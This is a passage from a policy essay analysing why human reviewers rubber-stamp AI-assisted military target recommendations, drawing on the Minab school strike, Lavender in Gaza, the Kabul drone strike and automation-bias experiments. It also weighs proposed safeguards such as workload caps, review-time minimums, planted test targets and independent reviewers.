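One detail in the UN report could change this assessment. According to Reuters, the mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had failed to verify it sufficiently. The other accounts describe an old entry for a fixed building and don't mention a commander. If someone expected to find a commander there, the target was fleeting and there was a better reason for speed, though the duty to verify would still have applied. The mission also criticized the failure to update the targeting intelligence and confirm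 that the building was still a military objective, so the United States may have relied on both the outdated entry and a report about a commander.

A defender of the campaign could argue that one wrong building among more than 1,000 is a very low error rate, and Cooper's testimony in May suggests something similar. Asked about 39 incidents described in a newspaper article, he said that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into all of them and that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". The UN mission, however, attributes at least one other strike to US forces, on a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as Minab, with 22 casualties. The United States denies carrying it out. Reuters describes the 22 as killed and wounded, while Anzalone describes them all as killed.

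A weekend is also a short time for 39 investigations, particularly in a country that American investigators can't visit. The Minab strike became known because it killed more than 100 children in one place and left fragments of an identifiable missile. A mistaken strike on an ordinary house might never have come to light. The number of known errors is therefore a minimum. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 or 14 mistaken strikes in a campaign of 13,500.

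### Whether to blame people, databases or software

Semafor's sources blamed people and stale data, not AI. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Later reports attribute a larger role to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's September investigation lists Maven as a factor alongside outdated data and satellite images (Kalinin, 2026, in *Провал разведки и технологий*).

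These accounts can all be true. Software that selects targets from a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval building. The error was in the entry, and a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake, as a CIA officer using three maps picked the wrong building in 1999. Maven's contribution was more likely indirect. When a cell can plan ten times as many strikes in a day, ten times as many outdated entries can reach a commander, but the people who update the entries don't work ten times faster.

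Better software might have prevented the strike, but only if commanders had been willing to wait for someone to look into its warnings. In February the military already had a warning that the data was old. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

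David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nothing published so far contradicts him, but this is less reassuring than it may sound. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports their concern, because a person who approves a target using only the information that the software used can catch an error of reasoning but cannot notice that a fact is ten years out of date.

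### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It called for deeper planning before attacks, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. Congress also ordered a new office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam's (2026) ProPublica investigation, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

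Wes Bryant, who had led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the office had been updating the no-strike lists but stopped when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut its staff. This bears directly on Minab because a planner who checks a target against the no-strike list will find a school only if somebody has entered it.

A former Pentagon official overstated the case in telling AP that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The mistake about the school had survived the whole time the office was at full strength, and Bryant, who started there in 2024, said it was already well known then that the list was out of date. Nobody can tell whether the staff would have reached Minab by February 2026 without the cuts, although buildings next to Revolutionary Guard bases would have been a sensible place to start once planners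 were preparing for a war with Iran.

The stronger argument against the cuts is that they left fewer people to object. In March 2016 a civilian aid official was the only person discussing a target in Mosul who realized that families lived there. Officers responsible for striking targets have many reasons to accept an old file, but a specialist in civilian harm has a reason to question it, and has the time if that is their only job. Removing these specialists makes it less likely that anyone will insist on a check when the commander is in a hurry, even if it doesn't explain how the file came to be wrong.

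The former officials have an interest in defending their programme, and some of Allam's other findings point to a different cause. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told her that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of permitted targets. These changes could increase civilian deaths even if every reviewer had enough time.

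### The inquiry and the official position

President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school, and around the beginning of July he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." He later conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. Hegseth has said only that the matter is under investigation and that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". Cooper's statement that the school "correlated" with a US strike is the closest a senior official has come to accepting responsibility in public.

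The military knew much more than it said publicly. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. After a preliminary inquiry, Cooper ordered a fuller one under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted an initial version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. A US official said the delay was because failures going back years needed further investigation.

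The third stage of the damage assessment had not begun by early July. In this stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Three sources told Cohen commanders almost always order it straight after a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said commanders could have run both together.

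Interviews with the people involved in the strike contained information that could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran, but Central Command restricted it to a handful of officers. If the database held other outdated entries, officers approving new strikes in April or May would have benefited from knowing which warnings their colleagues had ignored and why.

Staff at the DIA also had a recent reason to fear reporting unwelcome findings. In 2025 the agency assessed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and concluded that they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contradicting Trump's claim. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat after Minab. Kruse's dismissal suggests that by 2026 reporting a failed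 strike had become riskier for a career than approving one. It doesn't show that the military punishes officers who refuse to approve a target, and public accounts of the Iran campaign describe no such case.

Members of Congress from both parties have asked for the findings. On 13 July lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

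The UN mission published its conclusions in September without waiting for the American report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered the failure to verify reckless, not merely negligent, because US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The warnings that CNN's sources described would be strong evidence of this awareness if they reached the commanders, but recklessness would be harder to establish if they were vague or applied to most of the list.

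The Pentagon had still not published its report on 23 October. The report could settle several points that now rest on anonymous testimony, such as the wording of the warnings, the number of entries they covered and whether anyone vetted the building before the war. The dates of the warnings would be the most useful evidence on tempo. If the commanders received them weeks before the attack, they had time to order new checks and chose not to, but if they received them the night before, the schedule left them little choice except to drop the targets.

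## Automation bias and permissive orders as rival explanations

Automation bias and permissive orders could each cause rubber-stamp approvals even in a targeting cell with plenty of time, no quota and no penalty for refusing a target. If either explains most of these approvals, easing quotas and slowing the tempo would do little to reduce them.

### Following a machine that the gauges contradict

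Some of the best evidence for automation bias comes from students flying a simulated aircraft. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and respond when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

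The automated aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one of 39 students ignored all six. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18.

These students had no quota, and the correct reading was on the same screen. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 percent. People can apparently follow a machine they somewhat distrust, perhaps because checking it takes effort.

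Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An army could therefore truthfully report that new software had made its targeting more accurate, even if its reviewers had become worse at catching the remaining errors.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several safeguards. Adding another crew member made no difference to the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Neither did telling them that they must verify each instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching them about automation bias cut the average from 3.84 wrong instructions to 2.59. The failure of the other safeguards is discouraging for an army that hopes to prevent rubber-stamping with a second signature or an on-screen reminder.

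But the moving target needed the students' constant attention, and a warning on a gauge lasted only ten seconds, so the experiments don't show what people do with ample time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* comes closer to testing that. When a facial recognition system made an error, participants' accuracy fell by 44.4 percent under high time pressure and by 31.1 percent under low pressure. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. More time may have helped a little, but many participants still failed to correct the system's errors.

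### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Respondents then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

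Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people most likely to defer. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often people relied on advice, not how often they were mistaken to do so.

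*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes on the same task, which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison of errors uses only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

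| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets made this error less than half as often, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to defer. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they can't rule out that West Point attracts people who are harder to sway.

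Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, which can be just as deadly as automation bias. They cite the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In the experiment, they count rejections of correct advice in about 45 percent of trials for both groups. That figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice. The count probably includes many people who already had the right answer and so did not change it.

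If future officers follow wrong AI advice in only about one case in twelve, automation bias alone can't easily explain a cell that approves almost everything. But this result calls for caution because the cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, the survey took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also make more automation errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Months of good recommendations could build a habit of acceptance that a short survey wouldn't detect.

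The experiment also gives little sign that people defer more to machines than to other people. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from AI and in 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reviewers may tend to accept what they receive, as they did in 1999 when a CIA officer picked the wrong building in Belgrade without software.

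### What the Kabul inquiry found

The American inquiry into the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul produced the clearest official finding that confirmation bias led a strike cell to the wrong target. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. The cell, based in Qatar, had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. It picked out one such car, driven by an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and tracked it for eight hours.

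Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes, along with poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike. Ahmadi received a computer bag, which a suicide bomber had also used at Kabul airport three days earlier. He filled large containers with water for his home, and the cell mistook them for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that white Corollas are everywhere in Afghanistan.

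A calculation shows why hours of watching might not have helped. Suppose the cell starts with odds of one to ten, or about 9 percent, that the driver is an attacker. It then sees him do five things that an aid worker would do just as often as an attacker, but judges each to be twice as likely if he is an attacker. The odds double five times, to 32 to ten, or about 76 percent. The correct figure is still about 9 percent, and another hour of video would only give the cell more events to misread.

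No published account describes software recommending Ahmadi as a target, so this case isn't evidence of automation bias. But automation bias and confirmation bias could easily work together. A software recommendation can supply the initial belief, and even a reviewer who takes the time to look may then mistake harmless details for confirmation.

The strike cell was also under pressure, because thirteen American service members had died in the airport bombing and the cell was tracking several possible threats at once. The head of Central Command said that the strike wasn't rushed, but Said concluded that eight hours had left too little time to analyze the intelligence carefully. According to Just Security, the rules were also looser than those for many other American strikes, requiring "reasonable certainty" rather than "near certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians.

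All three explanations fit the Kabul strike to some extent. Said found no violation of the law and proposed a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. He limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities. Just Security objects that the errors revealed flaws in methods the military had developed over many years. For example, CIA analysts working elsewhere reportedly had signs that children were present, but their information didn't reach the operators in time, a problem that training people to resist confirmation bias wouldn't have fixed.

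### Loose rules, faithfully applied

A check may also be brief because the commander ordered it that way. Kahn and colleagues make this argument about Gaza in a footnote. Citing the Washington Post's investigation, they write that early reports of Lavender's operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of the system reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

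On this view, the reviewer is like a border officer ordered to check only whether a passport has expired. The officer finishes in seconds because the order requires nothing more, not because of carelessness or overwork. Similarly, if a commander decides that a score above a certain level is enough to mark a man as a militant, a reviewer who confirms the score and the man's sex has done everything the rule requires.

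There is good evidence that Israeli commanders loosened the rules, including through an order that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Lucy Suchman quotes the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". A reviewer who had heard that from headquarters could conclude that long checks were unwelcome, even without a quota.

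The footnote doesn't disprove the reports of very short checks. Those reports concerned one type of target, and the longer times in the Washington Post may be for other types. The two claims also don't conflict, since a commander who accepts a higher error rate gives reviewers a reason to spend less time.

An approval can follow orders and still be a rubber stamp, as it was when officers checked only the target's sex. Such orders shift the blame from the reviewer to the commander, but they don't make the review real. By contrast, an officer who reads each file and rejects every man less than 60 percent likely to be a militant is carrying out a real review, though such a low threshold may be indefensible.

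### Whether an army can accept an error rate

Defenders of such rules point out that every army sometimes kills the wrong people. A commander who waited for certainty would never attack, and waiting also gets people killed if the enemy is firing rockets. Suppose quick checks are wrong in 10 percent of cases and slow ones in 8 percent, but the slow ones leave most of the enemy's fighters free for another three months. Accepting the higher error rate might then save lives overall. The law of war also requires only feasible checks, not certainty.

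The legal reply is that the duty to verify applies to each attack, while an error rate describes a whole list. If a list of 1,000 men had 800 who were certainly militants and 200 who were as likely as not to be civilians, about 900 would be militants and the list would be 90 percent accurate. An army that looked only at the average would treat all 1,000 alike, but the duty to verify each target requires it to find the 200 doubtful cases and do whatever further checking is feasible. Spending an hour on each of those 200 would take 20 people one ten-hour day.

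Feasibility therefore depends on what another check would require, not on whether the overall error rate seems tolerable. A policy of accepting 10 percent errors does not excuse skipping a phone call that could settle a doubtful case. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at RUSI, similarly argues that commanders must understand the evidence and logic behind any recommended strike. Unless the software identifies a person with near certainty, Sylvia writes, other intelligence should corroborate the identification.

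The same problem arises with fixed limits on civilian deaths. Sylvia notes that the United States also used a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such a number can help if officers use it to decide when to ask a superior and still weigh the harm of every strike below it. If they treat it as permission for any strike below the limit, nobody compares the expected deaths with what that strike would achieve.

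Sylvia doubts that lawyers could have examined every Israeli strike closely, given how many there were, and suggests that legal advice may sometimes have meant ticking "yes" or "no" against an acceptable number of deaths. If so, the fixed limit let lawyers review strikes quickly when the number of strikes made slower review difficult.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about when review should improve.

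| What changes | Automation bias | Institutional pressure | Permissive orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work slows and there is no quota | Reviewers still pass the software's errors | Reviews get longer and catch more | Reviews stay brief wherever the rule allows |
| Tempo rises, then falls | Errors continue throughout | Review time falls, then recovers | Nothing changes until the rule does |
| Two units have the same rule and software but different demands | They perform about equally | The unit under more pressure checks less | They check about equally |
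| A person makes the recommendation instead of software | Reviewers check more | No change | No change, unless the rule treats the two differently |

Patent examiners granted more applications as their review time fell, with no software recommending approval, which is good evidence for institutional pressure. But Azmat Khan found misidentification as often in planned strikes on Islamic State as in urgent ones, and peacetime reviews failed to catch outdated data about the school in Minab. These cases suggest that reviewers can fail even when they have time, but they aren't clear evidence of automation bias, because people made the original errors.

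In Gaza, the timing of the change fits permissive orders fairly well, because the army reportedly dropped individual checks of Lavender's output about two weeks into the war. Automation bias would more likely have grown gradually as officers got used to the software. But the prewar target bank had also run out by then, so institutional pressure would also explain a change in those weeks. The differences between Israeli units also fit more than one explanation, because some units may have faced harder targets or had different local orders.

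The best evidence that pressure mattered in Gaza is that officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days when too few people scored high enough. If rules loosen whenever targets run short, permissive orders are partly a result of the demand for targets. They can also have other causes. Sylvia argues that the Israeli military was willing to inflict immense harm on civilians to reduce the risk to its own soldiers. That willingness could produce loose rules even if no commander cared how many targets the cell found.

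Records from a quiet week under unchanged rules would best distinguish these explanations. If reviewers still took 20 seconds when they had an hour, the likely causes would be orders or habit. If they took longer and caught more errors, time pressure was probably the problem. If they took longer but still approved the software's mistakes, automation bias would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have published such records for Gaza, even for the period after the Israeli army tightened its rules.

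### How institutions can change automation bias

Experiments on accountability suggest that institutions can make automation bias stronger or weaker. In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that they were less likely both to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the machine hadn't announced. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less bias among people in a simulated cockpit who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

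Accountability probably reduces automation bias because people who expect to justify a decision look at more of the evidence first. In a targeting cell, superiors decide what officers have to justify. Officers have a reason to question the software if they must explain every mistaken approval, but a reason to accept its recommendations if they must explain every shortfall in targets. The same person could therefore show much more automation bias under one commander than under another. This is an extrapolation from the experiments, which held people accountable for doing the task well and didn't test a demand for more targets.

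The evidence on accountability is also thin. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation, and most accountability experiments seem to have been short. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew simulated flights, and telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Announcing a new accountability policy in an army might therefore change very little if officers don't believe it.

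Small features of the work can also matter. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's wrong suggestions if rejecting one meant typing in the correct value. A targeting cell creates a similar incentive if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation. However, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance in that experiment, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Two officers under identical pressure may therefore perform quite differently, although institutions can influence this through their choice of reviewers.

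Several writers combine the causes. Sylvia thinks the hurried reviews reported in Gaza probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce and approve targets, and fatigue. In Suchman's account, permissive orders created the pressure, because a policy that allowed more bombing led directly to the need for an unbroken stream of targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are responsible for the result, even if it looks like one operator's bias. In 2003, errors by automated Patriot missile defences contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

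Sylvia also describes how a shortage of targets can loosen the rules that apply without anyone rewriting them. Militaries often have less stringent rules for targets of opportunity than for planned ones, and less time to estimate civilian harm. As the Israeli military used up its target bank, it apparently shifted towards targets of opportunity, so more of its decisions fell under the looser rules and reviewers had less time to make them.

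## Ways to protect the time and freedom to refuse a target

Proposals for restoring real review range from dropping target counts to hiding false targets in the queue. No army seems to have published a test of any of them in a working targeting cell, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, airports and cockpits. Officers who want to keep up the pace of strikes could also get around most of these measures.

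### Target counts and workload limits

The easiest change is to use target counts only for planning and keep them out of officers' evaluations. This removes the reward that, in the multitask model, draws effort away from checking, but it does not reduce time pressure.

Unwritten quotas can also survive a formal ban. In 2010 New York State extended its ban on police ticket quotas to stops and arrests, yet a group of New York City officers later sued, alleging that commanders still enforced quotas. An army could check for unwritten quotas by asking analysts in an anonymous survey what they think their superiors judge them on.

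A cap on the number of files each reviewer handles limits the pace of review. American medical laboratories have had such a cap for decades. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through cervical smears and missing cancers. Federal rules now let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require that those 100 be spread over at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes a slide at the fastest pace allowed. Regulators also required rechecks and proficiency tests, so it is hard to tell how much the cap itself helped.

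Capping each reviewer in a targeting cell at 60 files per ten-hour shift would allow an average of ten minutes per file, and 1,000 files a day would then require 17 reviewers. At present, the software's speed can determine the workload. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which the number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the system produces them, and they cite research showing that oversight gets worse when one person supervises several machines under time pressure.

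The ceiling should cover every file reviewed. If it covered only approvals, a commander could send 500 files to get 60 signatures. Even with a ceiling on all files, reviewers could rush through their 60 in the first hour, and analysts could put five buildings into one file. The ceiling could also become a quota if commanders came to expect 60 files from everyone. The laboratory rules address this risk by forbidding employers to treat the limit as a performance target.

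### The five-second floor

Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could hardly grasp what was happening on the road, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. To set an upper limit, Viteznik cites combat research in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification less reliable.

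The delay in that research made the information older, so the upper limit doesn't show that longer reviews do harm. A reviewer who takes another minute can still look at current data. The driving studies are also a poor guide to a targeting cell, because a driver has to take in a scene that is in plain view, while a reviewer has to find out whether a building still matches its description in the file.

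The proposed five-second minimum would let one person approve all 13,500 American strikes in Iran in under 19 hours. The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval took about 20 seconds per target, four times as long. Five seconds would also be too short for the naval officer in Viteznik's own example to question the confidence score.

Viteznik doesn't claim that five seconds guarantees good judgment. She accepts that a five-second minimum wouldn't have solved the problem in 2003, when a Patriot missile operator had less than ten seconds before the system shot down a British Tornado jet. She wants commanders to require more time where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. The minimum would at least stop software from carrying out its own recommendation before anyone could read it. That would help a ship's crew deciding about an approaching boat, but it would add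 almost nothing to the review of a planned strike. It could do harm if lawyers cited five seconds as proof of proper review.

Longer minimum review times are also easy to game, because a reviewer could open 20 files at once and let the time run on all of them. It would be better to require a particular check, such as comparing a recent image of every fixed building with an older one. At Minab, more time with the same outdated file would probably not have helped.

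### Urgent defense and planned strikes

Military critics can object that these delays all help the enemy. A rocket launcher can drive away while a reviewer waits out the required time, and an enemy who learned of a limit on reviews could use it up with decoys. Viteznik concedes that if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second wait would put American forces at a disadvantage. She therefore exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and would let commanders waive the rule when operations require it.

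These objections are strong when troops are under fire but much weaker for a planned strike on a building. In an invented example, a commander holds back 300 buildings for a day of fresh checks. The enemy empties three of them in that time, and the checks find six that are no longer military. The delay loses the commander 1 percent of the targets but prevents six wrongful strikes. The commander would lose more targets in a surprise attack, when the enemy starts moving everything at once, but could still strike the launchers first.

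The commander demanding more strikes should not grant the waivers for urgent ones. Talon Anvil, the American strike cell in Syria, came to label most of its strikes self-defense, and claims of urgency could spread in the same way. Officers who claim urgency could be required to record what harm they expect in the next hour if they wait, and an auditor from another command could compare a sample of these claims with the video.

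Some procedure is possible even for urgent strikes. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by a partner's software, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. It proposes a script of five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Five questions in 30 seconds allows six seconds each, so the script mostly works as a reminder of what to doubt. The article also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes, with a maximum delay that the unit sets in advance. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, however, a second crew member didn't reduce errors, so the second approver would probably need different information to help much.

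### Recording refusals and planting bad targets

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when software becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording how often and why operators reject a recommendation. The reasons would show whether reviewers question who or what the target is, or only send back files with missing paperwork.

Requiring reviewers to record their reasons can make refusal harder, as extra typing did in the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, so approving a target should take at least as much writing as refusing one. If a commander who wanted to look careful expected one refusal in ten, analysts would soon submit enough weak files to be refused to meet that figure.

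The number of refusals doesn't show how many bad targets reviewers approve. Airports measure how often screeners miss weapons by using threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Investigators also try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports.

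Suppose an inspector slips 20 bad targets into a cell's queue, and the reviewers approve 15 of them. They caught five, so the estimated detection rate is

5 ÷ 20 = 25%

The estimate is the same whether the cell approves 60 percent of all its files or 99 percent. But with only 20 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49 percent, so the cell might be catching almost half of bad targets or fewer than one in ten. If it caught 20 of 80, the estimate would still be 25 percent, but the interval would narrow to 16–36 percent.

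The inspector also needs to know how often the cell refuses sound targets. If it refuses 25 percent of those too, its reviewers can't tell good files from bad ones. If it refuses only 5 percent, they can probably tell some of them apart, because a cell that refused 5 percent of files at random would catch five or more of the 20 bad targets in only about one test in 400.

Planted bad files might also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who almost never sees a bad file may become inattentive in the same way. For the same reason, reviewers will catch a larger share of bad files in a test with many planted ones than they normally do.

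The result also depends on what the inspector plants. Nearly anyone would catch a hospital that is on the no-strike list. A harder and more useful test is a former naval building that only a source outside the folder identifies as a school, or a set of coordinates that matches the database because both contain the same error. Reviewers may learn to recognize planted files by their formatting, or warn each other that a test is under way. The worst failure would be a planted target reaching an aircraft. To prevent this, the software would have to identify it as a test and remove it as soon as the reviewer signs, and inspectors should not run such tests during urgent defense.

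### Outside reviewers and protection for delay

An independent reviewer helps mainly by reducing the penalty for refusal, because someone outside the strike chain doesn't depend on its commander for promotion. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme was meant to place specialists inside targeting teams, but the department had cut it by about 90 percent before the Iran war. Current and former staff said it was impossible to know whether a fuller team would have prevented deaths in Iran or Yemen, but they thought it could have made a difference.

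Specialists inside the team see a target file early, when it is still easy to change. But after months beside the same colleagues, they may start to share the team's assumptions, especially if its commander writes their evaluations. Another command could write them instead. The specialists also need some power, such as the right to delay a planned strike for 24 hours unless a senior officer overrules them in writing. The aid official who objected to the Mosul strike in 2016 had no such right.

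Commanders could get round this by sending the specialist 50 files with only an hour left before the deadline, or by withholding information, and an outside reviewer can't do much without a right to see the records. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that defense leaders had "withheld access" to the tools that track the civilian-harm programme.

Officers inside the chain also need protection if they delay a strike. Many airlines promise not to penalize pilots for breaking off a landing, which also causes a delay. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety group, found that crews break off only about 3 percent of the approaches that fail the industry's criteria for a stable landing. Most of the approaches they continue end safely, which presumably encourages pilots to continue the next time.

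A written promise may therefore change little in a targeting cell. It would be more convincing if commanders asked at each briefing which planned targets someone had held back, and treated a reasonable delay as good work even when the target turned out to be valid. This would lower the penalty for refusing in the approval formula. An officer could abuse the protection by holding every target, but a time limit on each hold and a record of the reasons would expose that fairly quickly. The Cove's article ends by telling soldiers, "You can say no", but none of the procedures it proposes protects a soldier who does.

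### What changed after Minab

Since the school strike, Central Command has worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes Maven, on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public sources and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

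These changes address the stale data that put the school on the list. None of the changes made public seems to give reviewers more time, a lighter workload or more power to refuse. Maven also can't correct the military's official databases by itself. If an analyst confirms that a building is a school but nobody updates the database, the same error could appear on the next target list.

Automated checks could help reviewers a great deal, or give them a reason to stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and reviewers working alone find 25 of those 50. Software then flags some of the 50, and the reviewers confirm every correct flag.

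| | Outdated targets missed if reviewers check only flagged files | Missed if they also check the rest as before |
|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 25 |
| Software flags 40 of the 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Software flags 20 of the 50 | 30 | 15 |

If reviewers become lazy, good software still improves the result but mediocre software makes it worse, and the cell can't tell which kind it has without testing. Research that Richard and colleagues cite suggests that some laziness is likely. More automation usually improves routine performance, but people then pay less attention and recover less well when the automation fails. An inspector could test for inattention by planting outdated targets and switching off the flags that should warn about them.

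In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of Maven's first uses in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. That was an early version of Maven, and harm can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes.

A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old. For planned targets, an unresolved flag could block the strike until a named person has checked it. The software would then need to raise few false alarms, or reviewers would learn to clear flags without checking them, as they once did when approving targets.

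### Bills in Congress

New rules would come mainly through the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

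The House committee's version would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack, Hudson reports. This would help close the gap that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave around decision-support systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, defense analyst Bryan Clark links the provision to the heavy use of such software to plan strikes on Iran.

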